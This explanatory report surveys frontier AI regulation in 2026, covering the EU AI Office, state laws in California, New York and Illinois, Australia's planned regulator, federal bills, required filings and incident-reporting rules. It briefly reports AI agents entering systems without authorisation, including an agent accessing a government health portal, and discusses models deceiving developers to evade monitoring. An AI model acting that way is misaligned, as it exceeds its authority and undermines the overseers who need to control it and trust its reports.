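# Regulators that audit AI developers and limit research to safe and secure development

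## What an AI regulator does and which bodies exist

An AI regulator is a public body that enforces legal duties on companies that build or use artificial intelligence. The newest kind oversees only the few companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Lawmakers worry about a few severe harms from these models, including help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and models acting outside their developers' control. The European Union's AI Office gained the power to investigate and fine these developers in August 2026. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, and Australia plans a regulator. Britain and the United States run government institutes that test models but have no power to issue orders.

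All of these bodies know mostly what developers tell them. A developer knows what went into a model, what its own testers found, and how its engineers used the model before anyone outside the company saw it. Bank supervisors have the same problem, but they can rely on a century of accounting rules. An AI regulator has to obtain evidence about a product that changes every few months, check whether the evidence is true, and act on it.

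### Basic terms

A law on frontier models needs a definition that a lawyer can apply, and most lawmakers have settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Compute is easy to count but only roughly indicates danger, because better training methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations. A July 2026 bill from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia instead defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that put national security, the economy or public health at serious risk (Senator Warner's office, 2026). This definition tracks danger more closely, but somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law covers it.

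A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its models. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model internally, whether or not the company ever releases it. Regulators care about internal deployment because a model that writes a company's code or runs its experiments can do harm months before release.

An audit is an independent examination that verifies a developer's claims and evaluates its practices against a stated standard. Verification means checking whether a claim is true, such as whether the company ran the test it described. Evaluation means testing a model or examining a practice to judge how it performs, which includes judging whether the company's test was any good. The distinction matters because a company can accurately describe a test that is useless.

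### One developer, from rule to sanction

Larkfield, an invented company, has just trained a model above the compute threshold. The law where it does business requires it to publish a safety framework and follow it. Larkfield writes that it will test each new model for the ability to break into computer networks before its own staff start using the model, and that it will run any model scoring above a set limit only on isolated machines. Much of what follows depends on this wording, because nobody could have shown a breach if Larkfield had promised only to "consider appropriate testing".

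When the model goes on sale, Larkfield publishes a transparency report, which summarises the model's uses, limits and risk assessments. The report includes a score below the threshold, but the regulator does not yet have any evidence for that score.

The regulator sends an information request, a formal demand for documents or answers, and an auditor goes through the company's records. The test logs confirm the score, so the statement passes verification. But the logs also show that the test took place three weeks after Larkfield's engineers began using the model to write code, which breaks the framework. The auditor then looks at how the test was run. The published score was true but gave the public very little information, because the testers gave the model twenty minutes per network and no software tools, while the engineers let it work all day with a full set.

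The regulator's options depend on the statute. By testing late, Larkfield broke its own written promise. Under a law like California's, which requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, the state can sue for a penalty. The weak test is harder to punish, because the regulator can hold Larkfield to a minimum standard for testing only if the law sets one. If the law requires only honesty about whatever testing the developer chose, Larkfield has complied, and the regulator can do little except press for a better framework next year.

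The chain can also fail in the middle. Without technical staff, the regulator would probably have accepted the score, and it would never have learned the dates if it had no right to see the logs.

### From review boards to "trust but verify"

Proposals to supervise AI research are older than frontier models. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2013), by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, surveyed proposals for dealing with machines as capable as humans. Its section on regulating research discussed review boards like those that vet medical experiments, support for research into safe AI and, at the most extreme, international surveillance. These proposals lacked detail, and a review board in 2013 would have had little to examine.

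Ten years later the idea had reached legislatures, mostly in the form of licensing. A licence is official permission that a company must hold before it begins an activity, so the developer must show in advance that the activity is safe. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) argued for safety standards, for registration and reporting to let governments see what developers were doing, and for enforcement powers, with licences as one option. Critics replied that nobody could yet say what evidence of safety a licence should require, and that the largest companies would find it easiest to get one.

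California tried something close to this in 2024 with SB 1047. According to a later analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, build in a way to shut it down, and submit to third-party audits. It would also have created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but he accepted that the risks were real and asked a group of academics for advice.

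The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025) proposed an approach called "trust but verify". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Governments face what they call an evidence dilemma, because regulating too early may entrench practices that do not work, while waiting too long leaves people exposed. The state therefore trusts companies, which hold most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and it gives public bodies the means to check. California enacted a version of this in 2025 as SB 53, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws.

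The approach has the weakness that the Larkfield case exposed, because a state that lets each developer write its own standard can catch a broken promise but can do little about one that was too modest. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues partly accept this, writing that California still needs to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models. Their view of SB 53 is generally favourable, but some of them helped shape the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author of the Carnegie study, helped lead the 2025 report and now works at Anthropic, one of the companies the law covers.

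### The bodies in December 2026

The American state laws in the table place their heaviest duties on large frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Body | Legal powers | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | Can demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their sale; fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |
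| California: Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | The Office receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal deployment; the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation | SB 53 in force since January 2026 |
| New York: an office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General | The office oversees large frontier developers and reports each year; the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 |
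| Illinois: state authorities under SB 315 | The law obliges large frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Signed July 2026; takes effect in January 2027 |
| UK AI Security Institute | None; tests models by agreement with developers | Operating since 2023 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | None; tests models by agreement with developers | Operating inside the Commerce Department |
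| Australia's AI safety regulator | Would enforce safety standards and impose financial penalties | Announced November 2026; not yet in law |

Technical expertise and legal power are mostly held by different bodies. The British and American institutes employ specialists who test frontier models, but developers can refuse them access. California sends its incident reports to an emergency-management agency, and New York put its new office inside a financial regulator. Of the bodies now operating, only the EU AI Office combines the rights to obtain evidence, test models and impose fines. Among the states, Illinois has gone furthest on outside checks. Its audit requirement is the first in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

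The US federal government has so far formally kept to voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), set up a voluntary framework for national security testing and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release. Ten days later, according to an August letter from Senator Warner's office (2026), the Commerce Department used a rarely invoked power to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. The two sides then negotiated privately for eighteen days. Warner was writing as a critic of the administration, but the episode fairly illustrates how much the federal government can do without a regulator, and without a statute that sets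 out the grounds, evidence or procedure for acting.

### Australia's planned regulator

Australia's plan for an AI regulator grew out of one of the year's incidents with AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a government portal for health statistics without authorisation, and OpenAI told the government only in September. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the regulator and said its standards would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country (Associated Press, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator*, 2026).

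The announced obligations run as follows:

- maintain security controls through all stages of a model's development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- submit models to independent evaluation
- publish a safety framework
- notify the government rapidly of incidents, including "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the developer's intentions

White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the regulator would work with Australia's existing AI Safety Institute, which would provide technical oversight. This would link testing to enforcement in a way that Britain and the United States have not. The government published its review of the breach at the same time. The review made 18 recommendations, including that developers must report unauthorised access to other people's systems. Albanese said the government had accepted them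 all, including possible changes to criminal law.

The government has promised "significant" penalties without giving figures, and White gives no date for the legislation. Government documents define frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the edge of current capability, but a company could not tell from this definition whether it had to comply. Albanese called Australia "the first mover in this space", although the EU AI Office had already held enforcement powers for three months.

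### American bills for a national body

Members of Congress have proposed a federal overseer several times, usually within the Commerce Department. A 2024 bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office there to work with developers to prevent misuse for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber attacks, as Senator Hassan's office announced in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. A year later, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose the Energy Department instead, in a bill that would require developers of advanced systems to submit information to it before deployment, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further. His bill includes a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial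 Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

Warner's bill of July 2026 would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which also houses CAISI. The Board would write and update the tests that decide which models the law covers, and the government would test those models before their public release. The director of the National Security Agency would share guidance on any threats found in testing, but the developer would not have to follow it and could release the model even if it failed badly. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* calls this a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime.

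Warner also joined Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey in trying to force a Senate vote on a bill for an AI safety board under the Commerce Department. *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) reported that the bill would require developers to share any new model with the federal government before releasing it to the public. Schatz argued that companies should not regulate themselves while their agents were already causing harm.

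The most detailed design is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. As introduced, it would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and sort developers into tiers by size:

- A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. (The printed bill has "10✖26", which is 260.) It would publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours.
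- A large frontier developer has also, over three years, taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would publish a safety framework, register with the Under Secretary and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows the framework.
- A very large frontier developer has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It would also hire a private verification organisation, under licence from the Under Secretary, to judge at least every six months whether its safety measures are adequate.

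The middle federal tier has the same name as the state category but covers different companies. A laboratory with rich investors and few customers could have federal duties even if its revenue is well below the states' threshold.

The bill goes beyond "trust but verify" in two ways. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so developers could no longer freely choose their own standards. Licensed verifiers would also evaluate as well as verify, judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. No accepted method exists for that calculation, and each verifier would propose its own for the Under Secretary's approval.

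The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal deployment of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill makes this procedure the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model for that reason. It might not have applied to the June order against Anthropic, because the department cited a national security concern and could have argued that this was a different reason.

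The bill's design has gaps. The Under Secretary could raise the compute and revenue thresholds but not lower them, even though more efficient training should give cheaper models dangerous abilities. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill mentions the office only in a definition, authorises no money for it, gives it no special hiring power and allows it very limited fees, yet requires the main regulations within 180 days. The essay suggests building on CAISI instead, which seems sensible because CAISI already has testers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the bill was still in committee in September.

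### Federal pre-emption of state law

Pre-emption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Congress can do this by statute, but a president cannot do it alone. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump directed federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds, but the order did not repeal any state laws. In the spring of 2026, Senator Schatz's office announced a bill by six senators to revoke the order, while the administration was again calling for pre-emption.

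Obernolte and Trahan circulated a broader draft before the FRONTIER Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but not from regulating how people use the models. Roll Call also cited a document from Trahan's office, which said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

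The FRONTIER Act is narrower in subject but has no end date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which make up most of the three state laws. States would keep their general laws, their rules on the use of AI and their protections for children. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and could sue under the federal act. The word "new" could lead to a lawsuit over whether the bill displaces laws already in force, but *Congress moves at tech pace*, another essay from the same forum, notes that the sponsor's own summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws to be displaced. The bill sets no delay for pre-emption, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and commission their first audits, so for much of that year they might be subject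 to neither state nor federal requirements in these areas.

Senate negotiators were working on their own text in September. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Two days later, a coalition of advocacy groups sent Senate leaders a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asking for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits as a minimum that states could add to. They wrote that Congress should not "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

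By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of these proposals. SB 53 remained in force, and the New York and Illinois laws were due to start applying to developers within the month.

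## What developers must file and who must file it

Whether the law covers a developer depends mostly on training compute, and California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 (archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) also covers a company that has started a training run and intends to pass that threshold, so some duties can start before the model is finished. New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) uses the same definition, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (signed as SB 315) uses nearly the same one.

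The EU sets its threshold ten times lower. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to match the most advanced models and therefore counts as having "systemic risk", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. The Commission uses a lower threshold of 10^23 operations to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Developers whose models pass only that threshold have lighter duties, such as complying with copyright law.

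### Estimating training compute

Engineers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments it trains on. The six comes from the operations each parameter is used in for each token: roughly two (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and roughly four more when the training software works out how to adjust the parameter.

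Here is the estimate for three invented models:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Lines crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | Neither |
| B | 200 billion | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10^25 | EU only |
| C | 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | EU and US states |

Another 10^24 operations of training, a ninth of the original run, would bring Model A to the EU threshold. The state laws count the original run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer applies afterwards. The EU also counts cumulatively, and a recital of the AI Act includes the computing that a developer spends on generating synthetic training data, which the state laws do not mention. The guidelines from the European Commission (2025) cover the details in an annex on training compute.

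For models that send each token through only some of their parameters, N should include only the parameters in use. If Model C used a tenth of its 500 billion parameters for each token, the estimate would fall to 1.2 × 10^25, and the developer would not have to file anything with California for that model.

### What the thresholds miss

Training compute is a rough guide to danger for two reasons besides better training methods. A small model can pick up much of a large model's skill by training on its answers. Training compute also leaves out the computing that a model uses after release. An agent that works on a network for ten hours with software tools may break into systems that the same model could not break into with a single reply.

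California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it cannot make the changes itself. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General write rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and the final version replaced that power with the recommendations. By contrast, the European Commission can amend its threshold without a new act of parliament.

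The states' $500 million revenue test covers the previous calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue. A laboratory inside a big technology company therefore meets the test through its parent's revenue. A well-funded start-up with few customers can fall below the threshold however capable its model is, and it then doesn't have to meet the requirements for a safety framework, registration and reports on internal deployment. The EU has no revenue test for its systemic-risk duties. New York exempts accredited universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models.

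### The routine filings

| Document | Who files it | When | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | In force in California; from January 2027 in New York and January 2028 in Illinois | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more content from large ones | No later than the model's release | The public |
| Registration | Large frontier developers in New York and Illinois | By 1 January 2027, then every two years in New York and every year in Illinois | The state; New York also publishes a list of registered companies |
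| Summary of risk from internal deployment | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | State officials only |
| Model Report | Signatories of the EU Code of Practice | By the model's release, with a short extension possible | The EU AI Office |

Incident reports follow their own, much shorter deadlines.

### Safety frameworks

SB 53 lists ten topics that a safety framework must address. The developer must describe how it sets the capability levels at which a model could become dangerous, what it does when a model reaches one, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also explain how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around human oversight. New York and Illinois copied the list.

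All of this concerns "catastrophic risk", which is defined narrowly. The model must materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of three kinds: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. On a plain reading, the second category excludes an attack on a power grid in which a criminal gang directs the model step by step, because humans are supervising. The EU's list is broader. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluator METR, says that the Code of Practice covers offensive cyber capability in general and adds harmful manipulation.

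California requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* calls the two requirements identical, but Kodama and Chen read New York's as more demanding. The topics are the same, but New York's extra words must add something to the requirement, so its Attorney General would have a better argument than California's against a framework that gave each topic one sentence.

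Developers must review their frameworks every year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Larkfield, the hypothetical company that promised to test models before its staff used them, could therefore rewrite that promise, start using an untested model the next day and tell the public nearly a month later. Until then, a court might hold the company to the version on its website, but the statute leaves this unclear.

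### Transparency reports

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or "substantially modified" model. The basic version gives the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, and the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. None of these items is about danger, so a smaller frontier developer could comply fully without saying whether its model can help someone make a pathogen.

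Large frontier developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took to follow the framework. They can put this information in system cards or model cards, the long technical documents that many companies already publish with their models. Illinois also wants the summaries in a machine-readable format, which would let a researcher compare results from several companies, provided the companies measured the same things.

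The developer has considerable control over when a report is due. It explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so a company that improves a model through many small updates may not have to publish a report for a long time. A model that is never released outside the company doesn't require a transparency report.

### Registration

States use registration to learn who the developers are and whom to contact. In New York, the disclosure statement lists the company's names and addresses, three contacts and its major owners. A private company names anyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or who held one in the past five years. The threshold for a listed company is 50%, so most would have no owner to name. Registered companies also share the cost of the office that supervises them. That office, DIGIT, has opened registration ahead of the January deadline,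 according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

From January, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current statement on file. This requirement differs from a licence because the New York statute gives the office no safety test to apply and no grounds for rejecting a complete and truthful statement. The EU equivalent is a notice to the Commission, which a developer must file within two weeks after its model meets the compute threshold or the developer knows that it will.

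### Summaries of risk from internal deployment

The quarterly summaries are the only routine state filing that concerns models the public has not seen. A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the Office in writing. In New York and Illinois, the state must agree to the alternative schedule.

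The word "any" weakens the requirement, because a company that assessed nothing in a quarter would seem to have nothing to summarise, unless it had committed to an assessment in its own framework. The statute also sets no minimum content, so one company may send the Office forty pages and another a single paragraph.

Public records laws do not apply to these summaries, and each state may show them only to officials who need them. These restrictions are reasonable because a thief or rival could use a candid summary to learn which unreleased models are worth stealing. But three states will soon collect overlapping reports from the same few companies, and the states have few technical staff to read them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators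 already use. New York's office already has discretion to pass its summaries to other government bodies.

### The EU's Model Report

The EU requires a much fuller document. The AI Act states the duties of developers whose models pose systemic risk in general terms, and the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns them into specific steps. Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed its safety and security chapter. Meta did not, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in another way, such as by comparing its own measures with the Code's. Kodama and Chen quote the Commission's warning that companies that don't sign may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

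A signatory writes a framework, as in California, but the Code specifies more of what it must contain. The developer must define tiers of risk, say which protections each tier requires, and estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. It must give the AI Office the framework within five business days of adopting it.

For each model, the signatory then prepares a Safety and Security Model Report. The main contents are:

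- a description of the model, how the developer trained it and how it is meant to behave
- the developer's reasons for judging the risk acceptable, including the safety margin and the conditions under which the judgement would no longer hold
- the methods and results of its evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant one
- the time, access and resources that the evaluators had
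- the protections in place and their limits
- reports from independent external evaluators, or an explanation of why there were none

Two of these items would have exposed Larkfield's weak test, which gave a model twenty minutes per network and no tools. The account of resources would have shown the short time limit, and the samples would have shown the model working without tools. California requires the transparency report to include only a summary of the assessment and its result.

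A developer must submit its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If it is acting in good faith, it can send an interim version then and the full report up to 15 business days later. It must also keep the report current, with updates at least every six months for its most capable models. The AI Office can read the report before release if the developer sends it early, but the Code gives the Office no waiting period in which to object.

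### What developers may redact

In the three states, a developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it redacted and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The developer initially decides what to redact, and the statutes do not require it to send the unredacted version to the state. In Illinois, auditors will see the full documents, but state agencies may receive a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

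Some of this secrecy is hard to avoid, because a complete account of how a model failed a biological weapons test could help someone misuse the model. But "trade secrets" is a looser category, and a company could plausibly use it to hide how little time it spent on a test. In the EU, the AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary, which the developer publishes if the risks make that necessary. European officials therefore learn more than Californian officials do, though the public may learn less than it does in California.

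### China's filing and security assessment

China regulates public AI services rather than training runs. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm if it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. These requirements don't depend on compute or revenue, so a company may have to file for a modest chatbot but not for a very powerful model that it uses only internally.

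The assessment has numerical pass marks. A February 2024 document from China's cybersecurity standards committee lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer. The company can run the assessment itself or hire someone to do it, and it submits the results with its filing. The authorities may then test the model too. The procedure is formally a filing, but companies generally wait for acceptance before they launch, so it is close to a licence in practice.

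Chinese officials thus get results against a common standard before a model is released, which American officials do not. The standard mostly measures whether a chatbot produces forbidden content, so a model could pass easily and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The fixed pass marks show that a government can make filings comparable, but also that companies will then optimise for whatever the government measures.

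### Vague promises and private definitions

The state laws define catastrophic risk, but the developer decides which abilities signal it, where to set the limit, how to test and what counts as adequate protection. Two frameworks from 2025, both written before SB 53 took effect, show how much the results can differ.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rates a model's biological risk as "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what older tools offer, towards making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before it releases such a model. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. An outsider with access to company records could check that the tests took place and that the group met, but would find it much harder to prove that the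 help was "meaningful" or that the safeguards were not "sufficient", because OpenAI interprets both words. OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says publicly that it has done so.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 has the opposite problem. It gives numbers. For biological and chemical weapons, the model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. For loss of control, xAI used a public benchmark called MASK, which measures how often a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true, and set the limit at a dishonesty rate below one in two. Anyone with the test results could verify compliance in an afternoon. But a model that lied in 49% of the cases would pass, and it is not obvious that honesty on this benchmark says much about whether a company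 can keep control of an agent.

A regulator could not tell from OpenAI's threshold and xAI's limit which company was more careful about biological weapons. OpenAI's threshold describes what a person could achieve with the model, while xAI's limit is on how often the model answers questions from a list. There is no way to convert one into the other. A model could refuse 96% of the questions and still give a determined novice what they needed in its answers to the other 4%.

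A sensible lawyer would probably advise a developer to promise less in these frameworks, because the state can sue a company that breaks a precise and demanding promise, while loose wording is fairly safe. The ban on false or misleading statements limits outright deception, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a vague statement is seldom false.

### Disclosure without systematic checking

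Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group behind the September letter to Senate leaders, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the law has no systematic way to find out whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law also sets no minimum standard, so a company could comply by writing that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. If a developer found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on sale, SB 53 would not require it to reduce that risk.

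The group presented New York's RAISE Act as the better model because the version the legislature passed required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable risks. New York then repealed that text before it took effect and replaced it with one close to California's. None of the three state laws now requires a developer's safeguards to meet a general standard of adequacy. Illinois will add audits in 2028, but these will check compliance with the state's Act, which mostly means checking whether the developer follows its own framework.

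Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the law as a response to the evidence dilemma, since disclosure now gives lawmakers evidence for later rules. Published frameworks also let outside experts criticise a company's methods, as the comparison of OpenAI and xAI shows. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the report behind SB 53, also partly supports the law's critics. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes the report's statement that "transparency alone is insufficient" and its call for independent verification, with the tobacco industry as a warning.

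The defence works better for some filings than for others. Public frameworks produce evidence, even if they show only that a company promised very little. Only the officials who read the confidential summaries of internal deployment learn from them. California must publish yearly statistics on incidents, the first by January 2027, but SB 53 requires nothing similar for the summaries. Lawmakers can learn little about which safety practices work if every company measures something different and nobody checks the measurements.

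More specific requirements would fix part of this problem without settling how safe a model has to be. A state could require every large developer to report how long its testers had to test the model, which tools the model could use and whether the developer's own staff were already using it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make, but the state gave up the broad rulemaking power that would have made it easy to impose a common format. New York kept rulemaking power, and its office can write rules to implement the RAISE Act and consider additional reporting requirements, including making developers send their frameworks directly to the state.

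## Incident reports and whistleblowers

A developer's routine filings describe its plans and tests, but a regulator also needs to know when something has gone wrong since the last filing. It can learn this from the developer, which must report certain incidents, or from an employee who thinks the developer is keeping quiet. In the summer of 2026, AI agents entered other organisations' systems during training and testing, and most of what they did fell outside the American definitions of a reportable incident.

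### What counts as an incident

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
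- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

New York and Illinois copied this definition, which sets a high threshold for reporting. If thieves copied the weights of the best model at Larkfield, the invented company, Larkfield would not have to tell the state until someone was hurt, and by then the thieves might have had the model for a year. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is even higher, at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Deception is the only thing companies must report before anyone suffers harm, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

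New York's original RAISE Act, which the legislature repealed before it took effect, was broader. It would have required developers to report a "safety incident" to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division within 72 hours, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The term included the theft or escape of a model's weights, and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Such an event had to give clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but it did not have to injure anyone.

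The EU's definition is also broader than the one the states now use. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, as draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) notes. Under the Code of Practice's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, a single death counts as a serious incident, as does a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of weights. The Code also defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, but it mentions near misses only as background to a report on an actual incident.

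### Deadlines, recipients and secrecy

| Rule | Deadline | The clock starts when the developer... | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief that one has | DIGIT, the office in the Department of Financial Services |
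| Illinois, from January 2027 | 72 hours | has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| EU Code: serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | as above | as above |
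| EU Code: death | 10 days | as above | as above |
| EU Code: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | as above | as above |

All three states have a shorter deadline for emergencies. A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police rather than the office that handles AI.

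When a reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose a Larkfield engineer finds signs in the logs on a Monday that a model has been hiding its activity from the company's monitoring, and the company takes three weeks to confirm it. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amended RAISE Act, the 72 hours would probably run from that Monday. In California, the company could argue that it "discovered" the incident only when it finished investigating, and so report on day 36. The EU Code also covers cases in which the developer only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm.

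None of these rules requires a developer to finish investigating an incident before reporting it. The states require the date, a short description and the reasons why the event qualifies, and a developer can amend its report later. The Code calls for more in the first report, including the harm, the chain of events and the company's response, but a developer can note any information it lacks. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

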